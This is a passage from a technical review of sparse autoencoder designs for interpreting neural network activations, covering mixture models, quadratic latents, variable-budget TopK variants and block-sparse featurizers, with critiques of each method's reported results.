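The mixture beat the SAE on all eight tasks, by 4 to 15 points. Geometry may not explain the whole difference, since Shafran and colleagues trained the mixtures for this test on the benchmark's own training data and took the SAE scores from earlier work. An experiment on Gemma gives better evidence that the mixture's centres and the variation within its regions both matter. Using only the centres barely changed the scores for continent, language and country, but it reduced the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39. The answer's position must therefore depend largely on variation within regions.

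Shafran and colleagues also broke activations into parts and calculated what share of the parts, weighted by size, was interpretable. The share averaged 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for public SAEs, but this gap is weaker evidence than it looks because the two scores measure different things. A mixture produces only two parts, a centre and an offset that can combine up to ten coordinates. Human annotators judged the offset by whether similar offsets came from similar texts. For the SAEs, a language model judged dozens of latents one by one, by whether an existing description fitted the text.

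Mixtures also have trouble with concepts that occur together. One region in Llama covered the word "National", and directions within it separated sports leagues, political bodies and historic registers. An activation can therefore combine a region with a second concept. But each region has its own directions, so the direction for sport in this region may be unrelated to the direction for sport in another. A linear SAE could use one latent for sport everywhere.

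### Quadratic latents

Bilinear autoencoders, proposed by Dooms and Gauderis in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), use quadratic latents, whose boundaries can be curved:

zᵢ = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where the v's are perpendicular directions and the λ's are positive or negative weights, all specific to the latent. The number of terms is the latent's rank. A latent of rank 1 measures how far an activation extends along one direction, regardless of sign. A higher rank allows boundaries shaped like ellipsoids or hyperboloids.

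In the example of six clusters in a plane, x² + 15y² is below 3.5 for nearly all points in the inner cluster A, centred at (1, 0), and above 3.5 for nearly all points in the other five. One quadratic latent with a suitable cut-off therefore detects A with an F1 of about 0.99, while a half-plane cannot exceed 2/3. The same latent could not distinguish A from a cluster at (−1, 0), because a quadratic latent has the same value for an activation and its negative.

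A single quadratic latent can also represent a concept with several dimensions. On a circle of radius 1 in the plane of v₁ and v₂, the latent (v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² equals 1 at every angle. Its value indicates whether an activation reaches the circle, and its two directions identify the plane. Finding the angle requires projecting the activation onto that plane, because the latent's value does not depend on the angle. A sphere needs a latent of rank 3, so the rank can differ between concepts.

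In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), the decoder reconstructs xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of entries in x, instead of x. The loss encourages each latent to stay near a learned value on most inputs and depart from it on only a few. This replaces a limit on the number of active latents, so whether a latent counts as active depends on the cut-off chosen.

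Dooms and colleagues compared three kinds of latents on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an open language model. Rank-1 latents reconstructed worst, sparse combinations of rank-1 terms did better, and unrestricted quadratic latents did best. They take this as evidence that concepts with several dimensions are common. But each kind includes the previous one as a special case, so greater flexibility could produce the same ranking whatever the concepts' dimensions.

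The restriction to sparse combinations also determined the dimensions that Dooms and colleagues found. With it, five dimensions were enough to describe most latents well, while most unrestricted latents had high rank. They conclude that low-dimensional structure emerges only when the design requires it. We therefore cannot treat the low ranks as direct measurements of the dimensions of Qwen's concepts.

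Some latents that Dooms and colleagues examined look like meaningful groups. One covered references to the United States, with small clusters for the tokens that make up "U.S.", and another arranged uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. But individual latents were unstable, agreeing by 15 to 50 per cent between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. The overall subspaces agreed by more than 90 per cent at similar sparsity levels. They did not test whether changing these latents changes what the model does, leaving that to future work.

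## Is it enough to let the number of active latents vary?

Letting the number of active latents vary removes one cause of the dimension problem, the fixed budget that limited TopK in the five-cluster test by Hindupur and colleagues. Several newer SAEs keep linear encoder scores and mainly change the rule that decides how many latents stay active. Only some of them reconstruct activations better than TopK at a similar L0. In most of the tests, the number of active latents could depend on how many concepts an input contains rather than how many dimensions one concept needs. None of the rules stops an SAE from dividing a concept among many latents.

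### One budget for a whole batch

BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents across a batch. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference from TopK in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which act like a penalty on activity. TopK in effect sets a separate penalty for each input, so that every input gets k latents. BatchTopK sets one penalty for the whole batch, so an input with many high scores gets more latents than an input with few.

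*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* compared BatchTopK with TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B at k = 16, 32 and 64. BatchTopK generally reconstructed activations better at the same average L0. It also outperformed JumpReLU on GPT-2. On Gemma, it had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but its reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than JumpReLU's only at k = 16. The number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. The lowest counts came from the token that marks the start of a text, which carries little information. The paper did not test whether the latents were interpretable.

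*SAeUron* (2025) found a similar pattern in images. It trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents per patch on an image-generating model, and detailed patches received more latents than background. The corners of images also received many latents, which is harder to explain by their level of detail.

A shared budget can also adapt to dimension, but only if it is large enough. Keeping the highest scores in a batch is the same as applying one threshold to all of them, so the earlier JumpReLU calculation also applies to BatchTopK. For the same five idealised clusters, with two latents per axis and equal total variance, BatchTopK gives more latents to the higher-dimensional clusters when k = 18, but almost none to the 126-dimensional cluster when k = 2. Neglecting that cluster even minimises the total error for so small a budget, because its coordinates are the smallest and dropping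 them adds the least error. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) makes a related criticism, calling BatchTopK's selection an "activation lottery" in which latents with rare but extreme values crowd out latents with moderate, regular ones.

### Predicting the budget

In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) set k according to the difficulty of the text. They used GPT-4.1-mini to score 250,000 passages from 0 to 10 on six criteria, including rare vocabulary, sentence structure and the number and abstractness of ideas. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the score from the activation at the passage's last token. On the small model Pythia-70M, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the scores. An S-shaped function converts each prediction into a k between 20 and 320. For example, a predicted score of 3.2 gives a k of 95, and a score of 9.2 gives 298.

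The AdaptiveK paper compares its method with seven other designs, including TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, on eight language models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. AdaptiveK had the lowest reconstruction error at comparable L0. On Gemma-2-2B it scored 0.62 on a test of causal editing, well above TopK and Matryoshka at similar sparsity.

But the training runs were very short. AdaptiveK trained on 250,000 activations in batches of 2,048, which gives only about 122 weight updates, and the other designs trained on the same small dataset. The comparison may therefore show which design learns fastest. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE of Korznikov and colleagues scored 0.72 on a similar editing test at the same layer.

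Yao and colleagues' checks also suggest that varying k contributed little. Making the S-shaped function steeper widened the range of k on Gemma-2-2B from 143–225 to 58–315 and raised its average from 188 to 232, but explained variance rose only from 0.738 to 0.742. When they instead raised the upper limit on k, average k rose from 214 to 415 and explained variance from 0.743 to 0.789. At that rate, the 44 extra latents from the steeper function should have added about 0.01 on their own, more than the 0.004 observed, so the wider range brought no visible benefit.

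In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) learn k without an outside measure of difficulty. They call the variation in BatchTopK "largely incidental", because several high scores may be redundant, so they don't necessarily mean that an input needs more latents. Instead, a small neural network takes the activation as input and predicts a budget k̂, which can be fractional. During training, a soft version of TopK gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to k̂. If k̂ is 2.5, for example, four latents might have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Because the weights change smoothly with k̂, training can raise the budget where doing so would lower the error. A penalty applies when the average k̂ approaches or exceeds a target. In the last phase of training, they freeze the predictor, round k̂ and use ordinary TopK.

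These results are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with two targets. Absorption measures how often a more specific latent takes over from a general one, as "labrador" might from "dog", so lower is better. Targeted removal measures whether deleting the latents for one class harms detection of only that class, so higher is better.

| SAE | Target | L0 | Explained variance | Absorption | Targeted removal |
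|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 80 | 80.0 | 0.882 | 0.159 | 0.026 |
| BatchTopK | 80 | 75.6 | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 80 | 75.0 | 0.869 | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| SoftSAE | 80 | 74.4 | 0.874 | 0.093 | 0.017 |
| TopK | 320 | 320.0 | 0.927 | 0.048 | 0.174 |
| BatchTopK | 320 | 302.3 | 0.928 | 0.072 | 0.062 |
| Matryoshka | 320 | 297.3 | 0.914 | 0.110 | 0.178 |
| SoftSAE | 320 | 302.4 | 0.920 | 0.029 | 0.250 |

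SoftSAE explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK at nearly the same L0. Its latents did better than the others' on both quality measures at the higher target, but Matryoshka's were clearly better at the lower one. On CLIP image embeddings, with a target of 140, SoftSAE explained 93.5 per cent of the variance. TopK explained 93.3 per cent with nine fewer active latents than SoftSAE, and BatchTopK explained 94.3 per cent with three more. A learned budget therefore has no clear advantage in reconstruction, although we would expect one if a fixed k were TopK's main limitation.

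### Sparsemax with linear scores

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sparsemax to choose the number of active latents, as SpaDE does. But it computes scores as a transformer's attention mechanism does, by taking dot products between the transformed activation and a set of transformed concept vectors. The transformation and the dot products are both linear, so the scores are linear in the activation, with no offsets.

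With sparsemax, L0 depends on the activation's length as well as its direction. Tripling an activation triples the gaps between its scores, and sparsemax keeps fewer latents when the gaps are wide.

| Length of activation | Scores | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Half | (0.45, 0.25, 0.05) | 3 |
| Original | (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | 2 |
| Triple | (2.7, 1.5, 0.3) | 1 |

If a longer activation means that the same concepts are present more strongly, it should not need fewer latents. Scaling all activations to the same length would prevent length from affecting the number of latents.

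On GPT-2 small, with 12,288 latents, the sparsemax SAE had a normalised error of 0.004, compared with 0.010 for TopK and 0.060 for BatchTopK. However, the test did not hold L0 equal across the three SAEs. Something other than the activation function was probably affecting training too, because TopK's error rose from 0.014 with 3,072 latents to 0.059 with 6,144, then fell to 0.010 with 12,288.

A test on CLIP gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues found that their sparsemax SAE used 24 latents per input on average, so they retrained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 24. They then replaced CLIP's activations with each SAE's reconstructions and measured how well CLIP could still classify photographs of food. Accuracy was 47.7 per cent with TopK, 75.6 per cent with BatchTopK and 80.0 per cent with sparsemax. BatchTopK and sparsemax, which let the number of active latents vary between inputs,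 did far better than TopK at about the same average, so variation seems to help here. It is less clear why, because photographs and their patches differ in how many things they show.

### Matching the dimension of a manifold

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct argument that the number of active latents can vary with the dimension of what is being encoded. If the data lie on several manifolds, and each point belongs to one of them, an ideal code would use different latents for different manifolds, and as many active latents as the manifold has dimensions. The paper calls this adaptive sparsity.

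VAEase modifies the variational autoencoder, in which the encoder gives every latent a mean and a standard deviation σ and then draws the latent's value at random. Training pushes σ towards 0 for latents that carry information about an input and towards 1 for latents that carry none, which then contain only noise. An ordinary decoder has to exclude this noise by giving the latent a weight of zero, which removes the latent for every input. VAEase multiplies each value by 1 − σ before decoding, so it can remove a latent for one input and still use it for others. For example, a noisy latent with a value of 1.3 and σ = 1 becomes 0, while an informative one with a value of 2 and σ = 0.01 becomes 1.98.

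Lu and colleagues prove that when VAEase reaches the lowest possible loss and the decoder's assumed noise shrinks to zero, reconstruction becomes perfect and the number of active latents equals the manifold's dimension at almost every point. The theorem requires at least as many latents as the manifolds' dimensions added together. It allows nonlinear encoders and decoders, so it concerns intrinsic dimension. An arc needs one latent with a nonlinear decoder but two with a linear one, as in a standard SAE. The theorem doesn't cover a full circle, because it requires that each manifold can be smoothly flattened without cutting.

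The test used two artificial datasets with known dimensions. One had three flat subspaces of 4 dimensions each, and the other had four curved manifolds of 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions. The test measured the average number of substantially active latents across each manifold. For TopK, k was set to the largest true dimension.

| Model | Flat subspaces | Curved manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| True dimension | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
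| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| TopK SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |

All the models reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but only VAEase came close to using the right number of active latents. Being able to vary that number was not enough for the L1 SAE, which still used two to five times as many latents as the manifolds had dimensions.

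On activations from a Pythia language model, VAEase had a lower error than TopK (39.5 against 45.1) and used fewer active latents on average (22.5 against 30). Nobody knows the true dimensions for these activations, and Lu and colleagues did not examine what the latents meant. The theorem and the artificial data also leave out activations that add together points from several manifolds, though language models are thought to represent a sentence with several concepts this way.

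### Two inputs with the same L0

An input can need many latents because it contains many concepts or because one of its concepts has many dimensions. For example, an SAE might have one latent for French, one for football, and two for the axes of a plane in which the time of year forms a circle.

| Input | Concepts present | Dimensions per concept | Code | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text about football | 2 | 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
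| English text about a date | 1 | 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 |

BatchTopK and sparsemax give these inputs the same number of latents, because their scores have the same values in a different order. If only one latent is allowed, the reconstruction error is also the same for both, since each input loses half its squared length. But the first input loses one concept and keeps the other intact, while the second keeps its concept with the wrong value, because the date moves 45 degrees around the circle, or about six and a half weeks.

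Two active latents can represent two separate concepts, such as French and football, or one two-dimensional concept, such as the date. We can tell these cases apart only by looking at other inputs. French appears in some inputs without football, whereas when the date changes, one date latent rises as the other falls. A test of whether the number of active latents varies with a concept's dimension must therefore hold the number of concepts fixed. The five-cluster test and the artificial data of Lu and colleagues do this by giving each point exactly one concept.

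The tests on real networks do not distinguish the number of concepts in an input from their dimension. Yao and colleagues' scoring criteria explicitly count ideas and do not measure dimension. Stępień and colleagues motivate their design by local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the data vary around a point, but their examples mostly show differences in content. The images with the lowest budgets of active latents contain one object, often a bird, on a plain background, and those with the highest contain text or several objects. Blurring or painting over parts of an image lowered the budget, which could reflect either fewer concepts or lower dimension.

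In language models, the number of concepts probably matters more than their dimension. Replacing a ray with a circle adds about one active latent, which would be hard to notice in counts that range from one to more than 80. To separate the two effects, one could build activations from one, two or four concepts, each with one, two or four dimensions, and see whether the budget varies with the number of concepts or with their dimension.

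### What a variable budget leaves unchanged

Changing how k is chosen does not change the scores used to select latents. At run time, the receptive field of each BatchTopK latent is still a half-space, with the same limits as before. AdaptiveK has no offsets for individual latents, so its latents rank in the same order for any two concepts that lie in the same direction from its pre-encoder bias. If 100 latents are active on one concept and 200 on the other, the 200 include all of the 100, so no latent can isolate the first concept. In the sparsemax SAE, if cold, mild and hot weather lie at −1, 0 and 1, all scores are zero for mild weather, so every latent is active there and none can isolate hot or cold.

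A variable budget also does not stop a concept from being split across several latents. In the test by Lu and colleagues, TopK had the correct budget of four latents per point on the flat subspaces, but it used 7 to 10 latents across each subspace because the set varied from point to point. SoftSAE did not consistently reduce the number of latents that share one concept. With a target of 20 it averaged 2.4, against 3.0 for TopK, but with a target of 320 it averaged 1.3, against 1.1.

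Rewarding a low L0 can even encourage splitting. In the earlier example, the shattered circle activates one of 36 latents at a time, while the captured circle activates two almost everywhere. A rule that assigns the fewest latents that reconstruct an input well will therefore select the shattered circle.

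## Do blocks of latents recover concepts with several dimensions?

Blocks of latents often recover concepts with several dimensions in artificial data. A block is a small group of latents that switch on or off together, so one block can represent a concept that varies in several directions. When the true concepts were known, single blocks recovered them better than ordinary latents did, even after the ordinary latents were grouped. But some concepts still split across two blocks, and attempts to train blocks of different sizes have failed, so concepts of unequal dimension remain a problem. The results on real networks are promising but harder to interpret, because several of the comparisons give blocks an advantage.

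### Counting blocks instead of latents

A block-sparse SAE divides its code into G blocks of b latents each. It computes every block's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values), keeps the k blocks with the largest norms, and sets the others to zero. Values in the blocks it keeps can vary freely and be negative.

| Block | Scores | Norm | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (3, 4) |
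| 2 | (−4.5, 0) | 4.5 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2.2 | (0, 0) |

The largest single score is in block 2, but block 1 wins because its two scores are larger together.

Counting blocks removes the incentive to split a circle into pieces, because a single block covers the circle's whole plane and always counts as one. It also distinguishes the two inputs that had the same L0 earlier, because French text about football needs two blocks and a date needs one.

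Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues used, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² added. They assume that each concept lies in its own flat subspace of b dimensions, which limits span dimension, not just intrinsic dimension. A concept is present with probability p, and its position is then equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V. For a fixed decoder, the most probable code minimizes

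½‖x − Σ D_g z_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − p)/p)

where D_g contains the decoder directions of block g and z_g its values. The Gaussian noise produces the squared error. The second term charges the same amount for every active block because all positions in the ball are equally likely. An L1 penalty, by contrast, charges more for a point between two axes than for a point on one of them.

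For example, if p = 4/128, σ = 0.1, b = 2 and the ball has radius 1, then λ is about 0.046. If blocks do not overlap, keeping a block lowers the loss only when the norm of its contribution is greater than √(2λ), or about 0.30. An L0 penalty gives the same threshold rule for a single JumpReLU latent, but here the threshold applies to a norm.

The formula compares a probability with a probability density, so λ depends on the units of the activations. The derivation shows that block sparsity suits data of this kind, but not whether networks produce such data.

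### Three designs and a rank penalty

Finding the best set of blocks for an activation is intractable in general. Fel and colleagues therefore propose three approximations, which they call block-sparse featurizers:

- **Vanilla** has separate linear maps for the encoder and decoder, and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms.
- **Grassmannian** selects blocks in the same way, but makes the directions within each block perpendicular. Its encoder reuses the decoder's directions, multiplied by one learned number.
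- **Group Lasso** gives each block a threshold θ, so the number of active blocks can vary. It removes blocks whose norm is below θ and shortens the others by θ. With θ = 1, the values (3, 4) become (2.4, 3.2). A penalty on the sum of the norms encourages sparsity.

Chang and Krutsylo (2026) point out in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* that the released code for the Group Lasso version leaves out the shortening. The code therefore works like JumpReLU applied to norms.

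SASA, designed by Dalili and Mahdavi, selects blocks as the Vanilla version does and adds a penalty on their rank. E_g is the part of the encoder that computes block g's values, and the matrix D_gE_g turns an activation into the block's contribution. The penalty is the sum of this matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it transmits each of several perpendicular directions. This should shrink directions that contribute little to reconstruction towards zero, so a wide block could adapt to a concept with few dimensions.

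The rank penalty also discourages splitting a concept across blocks. Suppose two blocks span the plane of a circle, and each is active on half of it. They reconstruct the circle perfectly, so using a single block would not reduce the reconstruction error. But the second block raises the penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if one concept fills a sphere evenly, the blocks are wide enough and the penalty is small enough, every optimal SASA with k = 1 uses a single block for the whole concept. The theorem does not cover activations that contain several concepts.

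In practice, the penalty only partly matched the rank of blocks to the dimension of concepts. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA with ten-dimensional blocks on artificial concepts of one to eight dimensions. The penalty reduced the average effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, still about four times too high. For eight-dimensional concepts, the rank fell only from 8.1 to 7.9. Explained variance dropped from 98.3 to 97.2 per cent.

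### Three runs of the Manifold Zoo

Fel and colleagues tested their designs on the Manifold Zoo, an artificial dataset with 128 concepts in 128 dimensions. Half are line segments. The others are circles, discs, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices, all scaled to the same average size. Each activation is the sum of points from four concepts. The score for each concept is the R² of its best-matching block.

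In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a similar test and got lower scores. Chang and Krutsylo later rebuilt the dataset and trained all three designs on it.

| Method | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram | Chang and Krutsylo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.93–0.97 | – | 0.97 |
| Group Lasso | 0.93–0.97 | – | 0.93 |
| Grassmannian | 0.93–0.97 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
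| TopK SAE | about 0.53 | 0.36 | – |
| SAE latents grouped after training | – | 0.60–0.65 | – |
| Oracle that knows the true subspaces | 0.99 | – | – |

The choice of design explains part of the gap between the block scores. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested only the Grassmannian version, which also scored worst in Chang and Krutsylo's tests. The settings differed too. Jerpelea and Ananthram used 256 three-dimensional blocks with four active, Chang and Krutsylo used four-dimensional blocks, and Fel and colleagues reported each design's best result from a range of settings.

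The subspaces of the 128 concepts must overlap, because they have 237 dimensions in total but share a 128-dimensional space. This particularly affects the Grassmannian encoder, which projects the activation onto each block's directions and so picks up parts of the other three concepts present. A random three-dimensional subspace contains on average 3/128 of another concept's squared length. With three other concepts of equal size, this adds an error of about 7 per cent and limits R² to about 0.93, even if every block spans the right subspace. A separate encoder can learn to cancel some of the overlap.

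The two SAE scores are not directly comparable either. Fel and colleagues allowed the SAE as many latents per concept as the dimension of the concept's span, and let those latents take negative values. If Jerpelea and Ananthram scored one non-negative latent per concept, a perfect score was impossible, because such a latent can explain at most half the variance of a segment centred on zero and at most a quarter of the variance of a circle. The average of 0.36 could then be close to the highest possible score.

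The scores with grouping are therefore the more useful comparison. Jerpelea and Ananthram used two methods that group latents after training according to their activity, which scored 0.60 and 0.65. Blocks scored 0.12 higher than the better method, a much smaller advantage than they had over single latents. When some concepts tended to occur together, blocks still scored 0.77 but the grouping methods fell to 0.41 and 0.59, presumably because they grouped latents from different concepts that were often active together.

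Fel and colleagues also tried to improve two other designs with multi-dimensional units. SMixAE's score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when they allowed negative values and selected units by norm on each input. A mixture of factor analysers scored 0.38 because it assigns each activation to one region. Its score rose to 0.88 when they added the contributions of its subspaces instead. Both results support modelling activations as sums of a few signed, multi-dimensional contributions, at least on data that the experimenters generated this way.

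### Concepts that split across two blocks

The average of 0.77 combines clear successes with clear failures. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten SAEs from different random starting values and counted how many blocks each concept needed to reach an R² of 0.8. Every count was one, two or more than eight. Segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always needed only one block, while the counts for the other shapes changed from run to run. Every concept fitted into a single block in at least one run, so none was too complex for one block to represent.

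Splitting occurred with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 would have been exactly one per concept. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made it worse, and every concept was split.

When two blocks share a concept, they usually represent nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace, rather than separate regions of its surface as in the shattering seen in ordinary SAEs. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. Both blocks began to respond to the concept at about the same time, and their subspaces briefly became more similar before moving apart. They suggest that each block learns from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces whatever distinguishes it from the other. Once the two cover different variation, there is little training pressure to remove either. They acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete, because two perpendicular parts would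 reconstruct the concept best if both were active, yet the blocks are often active separately.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, makes similar blocks compete:

1. On each input, consider the blocks in order of norm, from largest to smallest.
2. Accept a block unless its subspace overlaps with that of an accepted block by more than 0.1. If it does, skip it and record a win for the accepted block.
3. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, the one with more wins permanently excludes the other whenever they compete.
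4. Stop after accepting k blocks.

The competition begins after about 16 passes through the data, once the blocks have had time to specialise. Two blocks that share a concept can no longer be active together, so each must learn to reconstruct the whole concept alone. This makes them more similar until their overlap passes 0.5 and one of them permanently wins the competition.

On the data with correlated concepts, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered concepts from 77 to 90 per cent. Its rule treats a large overlap between two blocks as evidence that they represent the same concept. This is reasonable in the Manifold Zoo, where the subspaces are placed at random and rarely overlap much. In a real network, two different concepts might share directions, and the rule could then suppress one of the concepts.

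### Blocks of different sizes

When every block has three dimensions, a line segment uses only one of them. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that held up to three separate one-dimensional concepts. Widening a block so that it doesn't split a concept can therefore make it merge several. A single width would be especially hard to choose for the five clusters of Hindupur and colleagues, because a block wide enough for the largest would have 120 more dimensions than the smallest needs.

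Jerpelea and Ananthram therefore trained SAEs with 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks, hoping that each concept would find a block of the right size. They tried four selection rules, and all failed:

- **Ranking by norm** favoured three-dimensional blocks, whose norms are larger on average. Most segments ended up in them, and recovery of the curved concepts collapsed.
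- **Dividing each norm by √b** favoured one-dimensional blocks instead.
- **Subtracting a charge proportional to b** failed in a similar way, although they could adjust the charge.
- **JumpReLU with an L0 penalty**, which replaces the ranking with thresholds, also failed.

A correct assignment would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size, so the loss does not rule it out. Training has difficulty reaching it because concepts settle into blocks early, and moving one to a better block would raise the loss for a long time before lowering it.

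Blocks of equal size also reintroduce a fixed budget. Dalili and Mahdavi ran SASA on their mixtures of four concepts, where TopK with 32 active latents had done badly on the 16-dimensional concepts. With four active blocks of eight latents each and no rank penalty, SASA did much better than TopK on those concepts but worse on some of the others.

| Dimension of concept | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, SASA |
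|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 91.6% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| 8 | 96.7% | 97.6% |
| 12 | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 47.1% | 83.0% |

A 12-dimensional concept needs two of these blocks, and a one-dimensional concept takes up a whole block. Four concepts can therefore need more than four blocks even when their dimensions add up to less than 32. TopK can divide its 32 latents among the concepts more flexibly.

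### Dimensions and curves in image models

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real network, so Fel and colleagues compared codes by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. The total includes the bits for identifying the active blocks, their values, the remaining error, and a share of the decoder. With 4,096 blocks of three directions each, identifying 16 active blocks takes about 148 bits. An SAE with the same 12,288 directions but no blocks would need about 449 bits to identify 48 active latents.

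On activations from the image model DINOv3, codes with blocks generally needed fewer bits than codes with single latents. The best block size was between two and four with the Grassmannian design and between one and three with the Vanilla design, where a block size of one is an SAE with signed latents. Fel and colleagues trust the general advantage of blocks more than any specific size, because the differences between neighbouring sizes were small. The settings tested may also have favoured blocks, since the SAEs had at most 64 active latents and the block codes had up to 384.

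They then measured how many dimensions each block uses by its stable rank, which gives little weight to directions that vary much less than the strongest one. The average levelled off between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions, so they conclude that DINOv3's concepts are roughly three-dimensional on average. They also measured effective rank, which gives more weight to weaker directions, and found that Vanilla and Grassmannian blocks with 16 dimensions used about ten of them. The estimate of three therefore describes the strongest variation, and a block could need more dimensions to reconstruct its concept accurately.

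InceptionV1, an older image classifier, provides a clearer example. Earlier researchers had found neurons that respond to curves at particular orientations, and an SAE had found more detectors, each for a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues found one 16-dimensional Grassmannian block active at every orientation. As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traces a closed path made up of several circular motions. The three strongest complete one, two and three turns, and account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The motion that completes two turns repeats every 180 degrees, which may explain why some of the neurons respond the same way to a curve and to that curve upside down.

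Orientation has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but each of these motions needs its own plane, so the concept's span dimension is at least six. That is more than the average block in DINOv3 would suggest. To check that the faster motions were not an artefact, Fel and colleagues passed a simple circle plus random noise through the same block. Each faster motion then accounted for only about 0.04 per cent of the variance.

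Single blocks in DINOv3 also detected ImageNet classes better than single latents, and wider blocks had higher F1 scores. But for each class, the test used labels to fit the best direction inside the block, which gives wider blocks more freedom to fit the labels. Another block's norm tracked how much light fell on an object in computer-generated scenes, whatever the object was. Because the norm is a single number, an ordinary latent might also have provided it.

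Splitting occurs in real models too. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained three-dimensional blocks on DINOv3 and CLIP and found that most of the concepts they examined were spread over several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

### SASA on language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that this simple form of block sparsity does not suit language, where the structure may be hierarchical or depend on time. Dalili and Mahdavi tested block sparsity on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, mainly by measuring absorption, in which other latents activate in place of a concept's main latents on some inputs. They used one benchmark where the concept is a word's first letter, and added another with ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and countries.

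The GPT-2 experiment compared SASA with ordinary SAEs of the same width, trained on the same amount of text. SASA had 20 active blocks of six latents, and the ordinary SAEs had a target L0 of 120. The prediction score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next word from reconstructed activations, on a scale from 0 for blank activations to 100 for the originals. The description score measures how well a short description of a unit predicts when that unit is active.

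| SAE | Prediction score | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

SASA had the lowest absorption, but its reconstructions reduced GPT-2's predictive performance by 1.3 per cent, three to four times as much as the others did. Its blocks were also somewhat harder to describe.

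SASA's advantage on first letters depended on the settings. BatchTopK did better than SASA at an L0 of 60, and TopK did better at an L0 of 120 with twice as many latents. On concept families, SASA had the lowest absorption in all nine combinations of width and L0, though in one by only half a point. But that test treats a block of six latents as one unit and compares it with single latents. A wider unit can respond to more members of a family, so we expect it to miss fewer of them. With blocks of two latents, SASA's family absorption rose to 43.4 per cent, only slightly below Matryoshka's.

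Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether a classifier could identify which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, from the units that detect the family. The classifier was right 86.2 per cent of the time using one SASA block, and 68.9 per cent using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. The rule for selecting units put ordinary SAEs at a disadvantage, because it accepted only units that were active on at least half of a family's examples. It would have rejected seven perfect latents, one for each weekday, if the days were equally common, because each latent would be active on only a seventh of the examples.

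The comparison on Mistral-7B is less controlled. Mean first-letter absorption was 25.9 per cent for SASA and 66.1 per cent for a published SAE, but the published SAE had twice as many latents and an L0 of 285, compared with 80 for SASA. On GPT-2, absorption generally increased with L0, so the difference in L0 may explain part of the gap.

One block in Mistral arranged the months in a ring in calendar order. To test whether the model uses such blocks, Dalili and Mahdavi gave it prompts whose natural next word was a month. Removing the part of the activation that lay in the subspace of the best block for months reduced the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent, while removing comparable subspaces barely changed it. This shows that the subspace affects whether Mistral names a month, but not that position on the ring determines which month it names. The remaining 40.9 per cent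 suggests that there is information about months outside the subspace.

One block of latents for GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, and its activations for each fell in a separate region. The block may represent a general concept of calendar time, or it may have merged several concepts because it had six dimensions available. We cannot tell which from the shape of its activations alone.

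### Guidance from labelled objects

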